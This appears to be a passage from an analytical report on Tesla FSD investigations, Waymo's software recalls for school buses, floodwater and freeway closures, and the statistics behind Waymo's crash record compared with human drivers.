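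Most of the evidence has to come from Tesla, though the company can be fined up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million, for giving NHTSA incomplete answers. Tesla can ask the agency to keep parts of its answers confidential, so outside researchers may see only a redacted version.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA opened a separate investigation in October 2025 into Teslas that broke traffic laws with FSD engaged. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In most, the car ran a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. Electrek (2026) reported that the count had risen to 80 by December. Tesla told the agency it had 8,313 records to review by hand and could review about 300 a day. It missed the January deadline, and NHTSA was still granting extensions in March, according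 to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026).

Several cars failed at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, so the fault there may be repeatable, which is unusually helpful to investigators. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem, but NHTSA doesn't say how. A map correction would fix only that junction, while retraining might make the cars' behaviour at other junctions better or worse. A successful drive through Joppa would not show which Tesla had done.

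Some of the cars stopped at a red light and then drove into the junction while it was still red. A driver who has just watched the car stop has little reason to expect this. A car that accelerates gently, at 2 metres per second squared, travels nine metres in three seconds, which can be far enough to reach the path of crossing traffic. NHTSA is therefore asking whether FSD's unexpected actions leave the driver enough time to supervise it.

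### The driver as a safeguard

Tesla responds that FSD is a Level 2 system that requires a fully attentive driver at all times. NHTSA agrees that the driver remains responsible. Tesla's argument has some merit in fog, because a driver can see the fog and take over before a warning appears.

But a driver who sees fog can't tell whether the network is working properly in it. A car that holds its lane smoothly appears to see the road, and a driver whose car has handled twenty foggy mornings has some reason to trust it on the next. The driver may also be unable to see condensation inside a camera housing without opening the camera view. NHTSA's letter says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

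The human supervisor and the cameras can also fail at the same time, since low sun dazzles both. Supervision works best when the human can see what the cameras can't, and dust and fog reduce that advantage.

Small differences in reaction time can then decide whether the car stops in time. Suppose a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour approaches a stationary lorry that becomes visible through dust at 90 metres. An emergency stop from that speed takes about 48 metres. A driver who brakes after one second stops with about 14 metres to spare. A driver who has to look up, understand the scene and find the pedal might take three seconds, and would hit the lorry at about 93 kilometres an hour. A warning five seconds earlier would have given the slower driver time to stop.

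Tesla uses software to monitor drivers' attention. In December 2023, regulators pressed the company into recalling nearly all the cars it had sold in the United States because they found the monitoring for Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, too lax. AgriNews (2023) described the remedy as a software update that added alerts and limited where the system could operate. In its 2026 letter, NHTSA asks for any data Tesla has on how quickly drivers respond when they need to intervene, which activities Tesla considers acceptable while FSD is driving, and how the design keeps drivers involved when the monitoring isn't alerting them.

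Some of Tesla's publicity works against its own safeguard, the driver's attention. The letter lists 15 public statements and asks whether each implies that FSD is more capable than it is. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk shared a video of a driver making espresso with the seat pushed back from the wheel. When a user asked whether it was now possible to text while driving, Musk answered "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Musk also said that one update would "substantially reduce the need for driver attention". If that is true on most days, drivers will get out of the habit of watching the road, and the rare drive through thick dust will be more dangerous.

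Tesla also says that FSD is far safer than human driving. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and called the data analysis behind this claim weak and misleading. Even a sound figure would measure the combined safety of FSD and its driver.

Sometimes the driver is at fault. In one fatal Texas crash, the NTSB found that the driver of a Tesla had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. So a record that a system was "engaged" is not enough to blame it for a crash. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported three further deadly crashes in which Tesla's filings listed Autopilot or FSD as engaged. Redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about what the cars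 and their drivers did.

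## Waymo's recalls: school buses, floodwater and closed freeway lanes

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver on board to correct mistakes, so a software fault usually affects how the car behaves in traffic. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed recalls for five such faults. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy, and the cars don't necessarily have to return to a workshop. Waymo owns the recalled cars and can update their software itself. The notices include the company's account of what went wrong, which is detailed for the school-bus fault and much less so for the others.

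### How a courtesy feature sent cars past school buses

Waymo designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If the software calculates that the car is blocking one, it can move the car on. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), this older feature caused trouble only after the software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

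Waymo had installed the release on cars across its fleet by mid-September. The first event it knows of happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then passed it before the stop arm had folded away. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring.

On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side, passing close to children who were getting off. Waymo and NHTSA may be describing the same event, although Waymo's account has the car only slowing, not stopping. NHTSA learned of the Atlanta case from news reports and opened an investigation on 17 October. By then Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it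 very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing stopped school buses more often. They traced the behaviour to the combination of new predictions and an existing tendency to clear the way for other vehicles. On 30 October, a company safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. In the new software, clearing the way for another vehicle no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a school bus.

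Waymo completed the repair 56 days after the first known event. It kept its cars running in the meantime and received 12 citations that it links to the fault, the last on 14 November. It knows of no resulting collisions. After reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, its Safety Board decided on 2 December to file a recall. The notice covered 3,067 driving systems, all of which already had the new software.

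### Why a review could miss it

This regression was hard to find because nobody had changed the feature that went wrong. In a hypothetical example, the courtesy feature is a written rule that makes the car move on if the chance that it is blocking a bus exceeds 50%. If new prediction software raises the estimate for a stopped school bus from 30% to 60%, the car goes instead of waiting. A reviewer who compared the two releases line by line would find the rule unchanged.

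The new predictions might well be better on average across all the cyclists, vans and buses in the test recordings. They might even be right about the school bus, whose driver does want to leave soon. The result is dangerous because the rule has the car make way for a bus whose driver wants to leave.

Testing the whole system on stopped school buses could have exposed the problem, and Waymo presumably did some of that. But such tests often miss rare faults. If the car went wrong at one bus in 200, a test with 100 buses would miss the fault about 61% of the time. Engineers can also test features in combination, but 200 features form 19,900 pairs, and few seem worth testing until something goes wrong.

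Waymo's validation layer, which enforces limits from traffic law, did not keep these cars from passing extended stop arms. Perhaps the layer had no rule about school buses, Waymo had not yet installed it in these cars, or it received the wrong information about the bus.

The case is evidence against the strong claim that nobody can explain what a learned driving system does. Waymo needed only weeks to identify two parts of its software and explain how one had disrupted the other. It could do so because the prediction and courtesy parts were separate enough for engineers to inspect what passed between them. Waymo did not state in the recall notice whether the change in prediction came from retraining a network, though its world decoder, which makes such predictions, is a likely place for the change. If a network did change, engineers would know that its output for school buses was different,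 but not necessarily why.

### The remote assistant's "No"

In early November Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that it had updated its software to solve the problem. The district replied that the updates were "clearly not working as intended", according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. One car had driven past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road.

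The district had counted 19 violations and wanted Waymo to stop driving at the times when children usually board and leave buses. On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed its fixes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). It said the updates had "meaningfully improved performance" (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

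Some of the violations that followed Waymo's assurance may have involved cars still waiting for the update, since the installation took until 17 November. The violation on 12 January 2026 happened after the installation was finished, so the delay can't explain it.

At about 7:55 that morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of what happened next. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past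 the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed it.

Five human drivers broke the same law as Waymo's car at the same bus. The car had behaved better than any of them until it received the wrong answer.

The car appears not to have identified the signals with confidence, and it moved because a person gave it wrong information. The NTSB's account contains no evidence that the courtesy feature was involved. The November fix dealt with a different problem and would not have changed the outcome. Two days later, another Waymo car passed a bus on a special-needs route in Austin. The NTSB is investigating both incidents along with earlier ones.

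The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant answered "No". The picture may have been poor, or the assistant may have looked at it too briefly. Four cars had just driven past the bus, which may have made it look as if it wasn't loading. Each explanation calls for a different fix, respectively better cameras, more time for the assistant, or a change in what the assistant sees.

The design let the car proceed after one person answered "No". A wrong "No" sends the car past children, while a wrong "Yes" only keeps it waiting needlessly behind a bus, perhaps for a minute or two until someone notices. A more cautious design could require two people to agree on "No", or could keep the car still whenever its own software detects an extended stop arm.

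In the Cruise crash, the car moved off without waiting for its remote assistants. Waymo's car did wait, but the human check failed. The remote answer is at least easy to audit, since the question and reply are in plain English and someone can compare them with the video. NHTSA had already sought that kind of evidence in December 2025, when its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for the criteria that allow a car or an assistant to decide to pass a stopped bus, and for all video of any remote assistance. California has since adopted standards for remote operations staff, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

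### Most of the incidents came after the fix

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had worked. The agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo says it finished installing the remedy. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will assess the remedy and determine what caused the later incidents.

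Even if 51% of the incidents came after the fix, that doesn't prove the fix failed, because the period after it was much longer. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and very roughly 35 weeks of school followed before the query opened. If cars had kept passing buses at the old weekly rate, about 80% of the incidents would have come after the fix. A share of 51% would mean the weekly rate had fallen to about a quarter of what it was. The rate per car had probably fallen further, because the fleet was growing.

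So "most" could be true whether the fix did a good deal or nothing. Outsiders can't work out which, because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) found in the agency's filing. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. This is weaker evidence than a count of buses passed, because citations depend on someone noticing a violation and pursuing it, and schools close for the summer. NHTSA may be able to judge the fix better, since its December letter asked how many times each Waymo car had encountered a stopped school bus. It did not request that sort of figure for Teslas in fog.

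Nobody outside Waymo can yet say how much of the problem the stated cause explains, even for 2025. The Austin district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools documented six. Waymo attributes 12 citations to the courtesy feature, and NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from Austin. These numbers don't have to match, because a violation on camera doesn't always lead to a citation, but they are also consistent with a second cause that was present from the start.

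The later incidents have several possible explanations. The fix may have covered only some of the situations in which the courtesy feature took over. A later release may have introduced a new regression. The perception software may sometimes miss the lights or the stop arm, and remote assistants may have made more mistakes like the one in January. Waymo's cars record enough data to distinguish many of these. NHTSA asked for video of each incident alongside the car's planned path and the paths it predicted for other road users. Where the car's behaviour was still "not fully interpretable", Waymo had to add views of whatever else had influenced the decision. NHTSA assumed that such views exist, but an investigator could not assume this for a car in which a single network turns video into steering.

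### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles an hour. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed the car but did not stop it, and the water turned out to be too deep.

The car detected the floodwater but still responded wrongly. Waymo describes the defect as a tendency to slow for floodwater on faster roads without stopping, but doesn't explain the tendency in the notice. Stopping in a fast lane is also dangerous, and the software may have weighed the two risks badly, but a person reading the notice couldn't tell whether it did that or misjudged the water's depth.

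As a first remedy, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes on the day of the incident to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. It recalled 3,791 systems in May, while it was still developing a permanent remedy. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA told the company to file an amended report describing the permanent remedy.

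The interim measure is easy to understand, and an auditor could check whether a car stayed off a given road. How well it protects passengers depends on how well Waymo predicts floods. A blocked drain or a burst water main can flood a road on a dry day, when the weather controls would let a car drive there. The notice contains no figures on how many floods the controls would have anticipated.

### Closed freeway lanes

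*Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how Waymo prepared before opening freeway rides to the public. The company generated synthetic scenarios, varied the behaviour of its own car and of other road users in them, and worked out protocols with the California Highway Patrol. Despite this preparation, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures.

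On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a lane and into active roadworks. A passenger quoted by The Washington Times (2026) said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on 8 June to issue a recall.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to cars wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a planning fault, in which the car recognises the roadworks but enters them to avoid something else, and the second is a perception fault. Waymo used the same wording in the version it filed on 17 June, before it had described a remedy in any detail, and in the amended version of 2 July, by which time it had updated every car. The company may have known which cars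 had which problem and chosen not to say, but a regulator with only the notice could not check the diagnosis against the repair.

The repair addressed both possibilities. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered one. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and the whole driverless fleet had the update by 29 June.

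These notices repeatedly describe faulty priorities. The software put courtesy ahead of a school bus's stop arm, and it sometimes put other freeway hazards ahead of a row of cones. When Waymo writes that the new software will "more appropriately prioritize" construction zones, it may mean that someone changed a readable number, like Uber's braking limits, or that a network was retrained. An auditor would want to know which, because a retrained network needs testing at each kind of closure.

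The closed-lane problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. A California official told the Associated Press that three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 on 5 November (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles running a traffic break, in which officers slow all the lanes behind them. The car drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

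In the spring Waymo had listed 13 incursions in 38 days, and it has now listed 11 in 40, so the June update did not completely fix the fault. The update may still have reduced the rate of incursions per mile, because Waymo may have been driving many more freeway miles by October, but its notices don't give mileage. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, quotes Waymo calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents", which is hard to accept for a fault that had already led to a recall that summer.

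California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A DMV spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that "recurring incursions" posed an imminent hazard and that the latest ones came after the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets to "evaluate our performance", according to a statement quoted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The DMV had suspended Cruise's entire driverless permit in 2023, but Waymo's cars kept operating on city streets.

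On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a software remedy at the end of the month. The other was for intersections where a police officer or other emergency worker directs traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and that a collision followed.

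If the car moved because it could no longer detect the person who had told it to stop, the fault resembles Uber's in Tempe, where the software discarded its earlier observations of Elaine Herzberg. Waymo's public account is too brief to confirm this cause. The company finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall, and a few weeks is too little time to judge whether the update worked.

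### The same fault in every car

All the cars on a given release run the same software, so if one car mishandles a street, the next is likely to mishandle it too. This explains how seven cars could make the same kind of mistake in one day. Human drivers also make mistakes at roadworks, but different drivers tend to make them in different places.

If seven human-driven cars pass each of 10,000 freeway closures, and drivers make a mistake once in every 10,000 passes, there will be about seven mistakes, nearly all at different closures. Seven robotaxis passing each closure would also make seven mistakes if their software handled 9,999 of the layouts correctly and always failed at the other one. But those mistakes would all happen at the same closure, perhaps within a few hours and in front of the same road crew.

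The average is the same, but the software's fault is much harder to find in advance. Testing 100 randomly chosen closures with seven passes each would give about a 7% chance of seeing at least one of the human-style mistakes. The chance of including the layout that the software gets wrong would be only 1%, and sending more cars through the same closures wouldn't raise it. Real robotaxis are less uniform, because the light and the surrounding traffic differ from one car to the next. The notices also don't give the number of Waymo cars that passed the same closures correctly.

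Once a shared fault appears, it is easier to spot than scattered ones, and one update can reach every car. Companies also release software in stages so that they can catch a regression while few cars have it. Waymo took about a month to roll out the August release widely, but the first school bus incident it knows of happened after the rollout.

Shared software also explains the large numbers in the recall notices. In each of its filings on school buses, floods and construction zones, Waymo puts the share of systems with the defect at 100%, because they all ran the software in question. Very few had passed a bus or entered a flood. The counts differ mainly because they refer to different dates and versions of the system. The oldest figure below, from Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), concerns an earlier recall and shows how fast the fleet has grown.

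| Notice | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, May 2025 | 1,212 | Fifth-generation systems with software from before 7 November 2024 |
| School-bus investigation, October 2025 | 2,000 | NHTSA's estimate of fifth-generation systems |
| School-bus recall, December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth-generation driverless systems that ran the faulty releases |
| Flood recall, May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth- and sixth-generation driverless systems |
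| Construction-zone recall, June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth-generation systems able to drive on freeways without a driver |
| School-bus query, November 2026 | 2,895 | Vehicles whose remedy NHTSA is reviewing |
| Closed-lane and hand-signal recalls, November 2026 | 4,488 | Fifth- and sixth-generation systems, in each recall |

The construction-zone recall is larger than the flood recall, even though the flood recall included an extra generation. The flood count stops at 20 April and the construction-zone count at 19 May, and Waymo was adding cars. The query covers 172 fewer vehicles than the recall it reviews, possibly because some cars had left the fleet. Most of these cars appear in several rows, so adding the rows together would count them more than once.

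### Keeping the car off the road

New software and remote advice both have to work when the car encounters the hazard, whereas a smaller operating domain keeps the car away from it. A car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, and anyone with its location records can confirm that it stayed off freeways, even if they know nothing about its neural networks.

The Austin district had asked for this kind of time-of-day restriction. If Waymo had agreed, its car would almost certainly not have been on East Oltorf Street at 7:55 on a school morning in January, and neither the software's uncertainty nor the assistant's wrong answer would have mattered. Waymo would have lost a few hours of service each school day. It relied instead on its software fix, which it had good reason to think would cure the fault it had found, but a time restriction would also have protected children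 from faults Waymo had missed.

Restrictions are vulnerable because companies want to lift them. Waymo eased its freeway limits after Phoenix and again in June, and both times its cars entered closed lanes. The limits worked while they were in force, but Waymo misjudged when the cars were ready to return. To judge that, it needed evidence of how the new software would behave at closures it had not yet encountered.

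Before it lets Waymo back onto California's freeways, the DMV wants the company to demonstrate that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. It has given no timetable. To show with 95% confidence that a car would enter fewer than one closure in 1,000, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters with closures without a failure. A hundred cars passing the same cones on the same night would count for little more than one encounter, because they share their software. Strictly speaking, the count would also have to start again each time Waymo changed the software.

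## Waymo's crash record: miles driven in place of an audit

Waymo's cars have driven past school buses and into closed freeway lanes, but they also have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers on similar streets. Some people conclude that regulators can judge the cars by these results and don't need to audit their software. They argue that what matters is the harm a car does, which anyone can count because crashes leave injured people, deployed airbags and police reports.

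Nobody audits human drivers either. An examiner watches a learner drive for perhaps half an hour, and a learner who passes may then drive for decades. A driver who explains a crash with "I didn't see him" may be wrong about the cause, just as a network may output a plausible reason that had no effect on its steering.

In *Can we test robocars the way we tested regular cars?*, a 2017 post on his blog 4brad, Brad Templeton imagined two systems that had been through the best available tests. The one that engineers can explain has a safety incident every 100,000 miles, and the one they can't explain has one every 150,000. Over 300 million miles, that is 3,000 incidents against 2,000. Templeton thought it would be "insane" to require the explainable one by law.

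A reader replied that engineers can correct an explainable system faster, and that an explanation makes a death easier to bear. Templeton accepted that people want explanations for several reasons, but objected to "deliberately sacrificing safety for comfort". The point about correction is harder to dismiss, because faster correction also affects safety. If engineers could halve the explainable system's incident rate within a year, it would become safer than a rival whose rate had not changed.

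### What Waymo counted

Waymo publishes a running comparison with human drivers on its website. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The approximate counts below follow from its published figures.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
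| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |

Waymo's column includes crashes in which someone else was at fault. The human column comes from police crash records and state mileage estimates for the same counties, and covers only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Waymo raises the human figure for injury crashes because drivers don't report an estimated 32% of them to the police. It also weights the human figures toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes.

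The first adjustment makes only a moderate difference. Without it, the human rate falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower.

Chance can't explain the gap between Waymo's crash counts and the human benchmark. Waymo calculates 95% confidence intervals with the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare, independent events. By the same method, 183 crashes are consistent with a long-run average of about 157 to 212, which is 79% to 85% below the benchmark. The three serious crashes are consistent with an average of 0.6 to 8.8, or 85% to 99% below it. These ranges account only for chance in Waymo's own counts. An error in the benchmark would shift both reductions, and Waymo acknowledges that it can't easily put an interval on the correction for unreported crashes.

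Waymo has publicized a stronger claim than its data support. Waymo (2026) announced that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury, a number that matches the 841 fewer injury crashes in its analysis. But 841 is an estimate, not a minimum, and it would be about 510 without the correction for unreported crashes.

Waymo's own researchers chose these methods, but they have published them in peer-reviewed journals and released the data, so others can repeat the calculation. The crash counts come from reports that NHTSA requires. In 2023, Cruise reported a crash but at first left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. A company can omit details like this, but it would find it hard to hide an injury altogether.

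### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation, has checked the result by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written accounts of 736 crashes involving driverless or test vehicles from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which raised the companies' crash counts.

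That left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 and concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them.

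About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample (31 of 64) had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. This lowers the injury rate, but it can't account for most of the reduction, because airbags deploy whether or not a seat is occupied, and Waymo's airbag crashes are also down 82%.

The two analyses differ on San Francisco. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, its largest, while Teoh and colleagues found only a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain the weaker result. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS figures show a 76% reduction.

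Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the human benchmark. Teoh and colleagues put human drivers at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles across the San Francisco urban area. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, more than five times as high. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5, and the weighting towards dense districts probably accounts for most of the rest. Some weighting is fair, because Waymo's cars spend much of their time in those districts. But against Teoh and colleagues' IIHS benchmark, Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco would be 47% below the human rate instead of 90%.

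Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) appeared in January, six months before the IIHS study. Its scepticism is now hard to defend for injury crashes on the streets Waymo has driven, but it still has some merit for deaths.

### How many miles a death rate needs

Suppose a fleet has a fatal crash with probability λ in each mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without one is

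(1 − λ)ⁿ ≈ e^(−λ*n*)

If λ is high, a long run without a death is unlikely. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of λ at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

After *n* miles with no deaths, the true death rate is probably below three per *n* miles. The figure of 3,000 freeway closures for Waymo came from the same rule.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Turning the formula round gives

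*n* = −ln(0.05)/λ = 2.996/0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and it would be enough only if no one died. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles of driving, with 96 deaths expected along the way. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe by test-driving them before release.

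Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance in their first calculation by carrying passengers in service, but not without a fatal crash. On 19 January 2025, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker*, a Tesla travelling at about 95 miles an hour hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco and killed a man. The line included an empty Waymo car waiting at a red light.

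A fair comparison has to include that crash, because human figures also include drivers who were hit while standing still. Waymo's three crashes with a serious injury or death would include any fatal ones, so the total should be between one and three, unless Waymo is still waiting for a police report on another. The upper limit depends heavily on which it is:

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper limit per 100 million miles |
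|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

The IIHS data allow a better comparison with these than RAND's 1.09, which counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes and covers the whole country, including freeways. Human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles away from freeways, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage.

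If Waymo had one death, its rate is probably below the human rate. If it had two or three, the evidence still suggests a lower rate but doesn't meet the usual standard of proof. The comparison is rough because the IIHS figures cover earlier years and a different mix of streets. Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths because it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistically significant one.

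In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's comparison doesn't include this death because it stops in June and doesn't cover Dallas.

Waymo also offers evidence from simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Simulation provides evidence without waiting for real deaths, but the result depends on the simulator's accuracy, and Waymo built the test.

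### New software and new roads

Waymo pools 271.3 million miles from many software releases because smaller samples would give less certain results. An average over past releases may not describe the next one. The August 2025 release that sent cars past school buses was in wide use for about nine weeks, at roughly two million miles a week. If a release had made the cars as dangerous as average human drivers for those 18 million miles, with 19 times Waymo's usual rate of serious crashes, it would have added between three and four serious crashes. Waymo's overall reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers would have fallen from 95% to 89%, which is still large.

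Waymo would probably notice such a decline quickly from its less serious crashes, because injury crashes in this example would rise from about 1.3 a week to 7.5. Counting crashes is therefore a good way to detect a general decline, though only after people have been hurt. A fault that affects only one kind of place would be hard to detect this way, because a few extra crashes there would barely change the total.

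Waymo uses tests and a safety case, not its mileage, to decide whether to release new software. It says the crash comparison isn't meant to establish what is "safe enough". The crash record serves as a later check on the release process. If the process has produced many good releases, the next one will probably be good too. This inference is sensible, but it depends on how carefully Waymo examines each release, which an outsider can't judge from a crash rate.

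The comparison with human drivers is weaker here as well. A driving test works partly because examiners already know a lot about people. Someone who stops for one school bus will almost certainly stop for another with a broken light, and will drive much the same way next month. Examiners can't assume either of these things about a network.

A crash record can stop applying when the roads change, as well as when the software does. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, so its 82% figure doesn't cover the closed lanes that got it barred from California's freeways. None of its five areas gets much snow. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to places where Waymo has not operated.

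Some evidence suggests that Waymo's results carry over to similar cities. Of the five cities, Waymo has driven the least in Atlanta, yet it reports 87% fewer injury crashes there than human drivers. Its smallest reduction is 65%, in Los Angeles. A city with similar streets and weather would probably see a large reduction too, but Atlanta's result is weak evidence of how Waymo would perform on icy roads in Minneapolis.

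No one can extend the result to other companies either. The IIHS study compared only Waymo with human drivers, because researchers need mileage to calculate a crash rate and the other companies publish little or none. No national rule requires them to publish it.

### Violations without a crash

The 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes in October and November 2026 caused no collisions or injuries, as Rivers reported, so they would not change Waymo's crash rate even if its comparison included freeways. The 25 school-bus violations that the Austin and Atlanta districts documented do not change the crash rate either.

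The absence of collisions is weak evidence that the risk is low. After 25 illegal passes with no child hit, the zero-event formula gives a 95% upper limit on the risk of about 3/25, or 12% per pass. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but even a 1% risk would be appalling, and at that rate 25 passes would still end without a collision 78% of the time.

Waymo's supporters can reply that if its cars often put pedestrians in danger, some would be injured, and its pedestrian injury crashes are down 93%. They can also rightly say that human drivers break these rules too, as five did at the Austin bus stop in January. The low injury count is good evidence that such violations have done little harm so far, but much weaker evidence about a rare event that could kill several children at once.

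Self-driving cars can cause harm without a collision. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) describes a driverless Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March. Companies rarely have to report such delays to the federal government, so they are missing from the statistics even if a patient gets worse.

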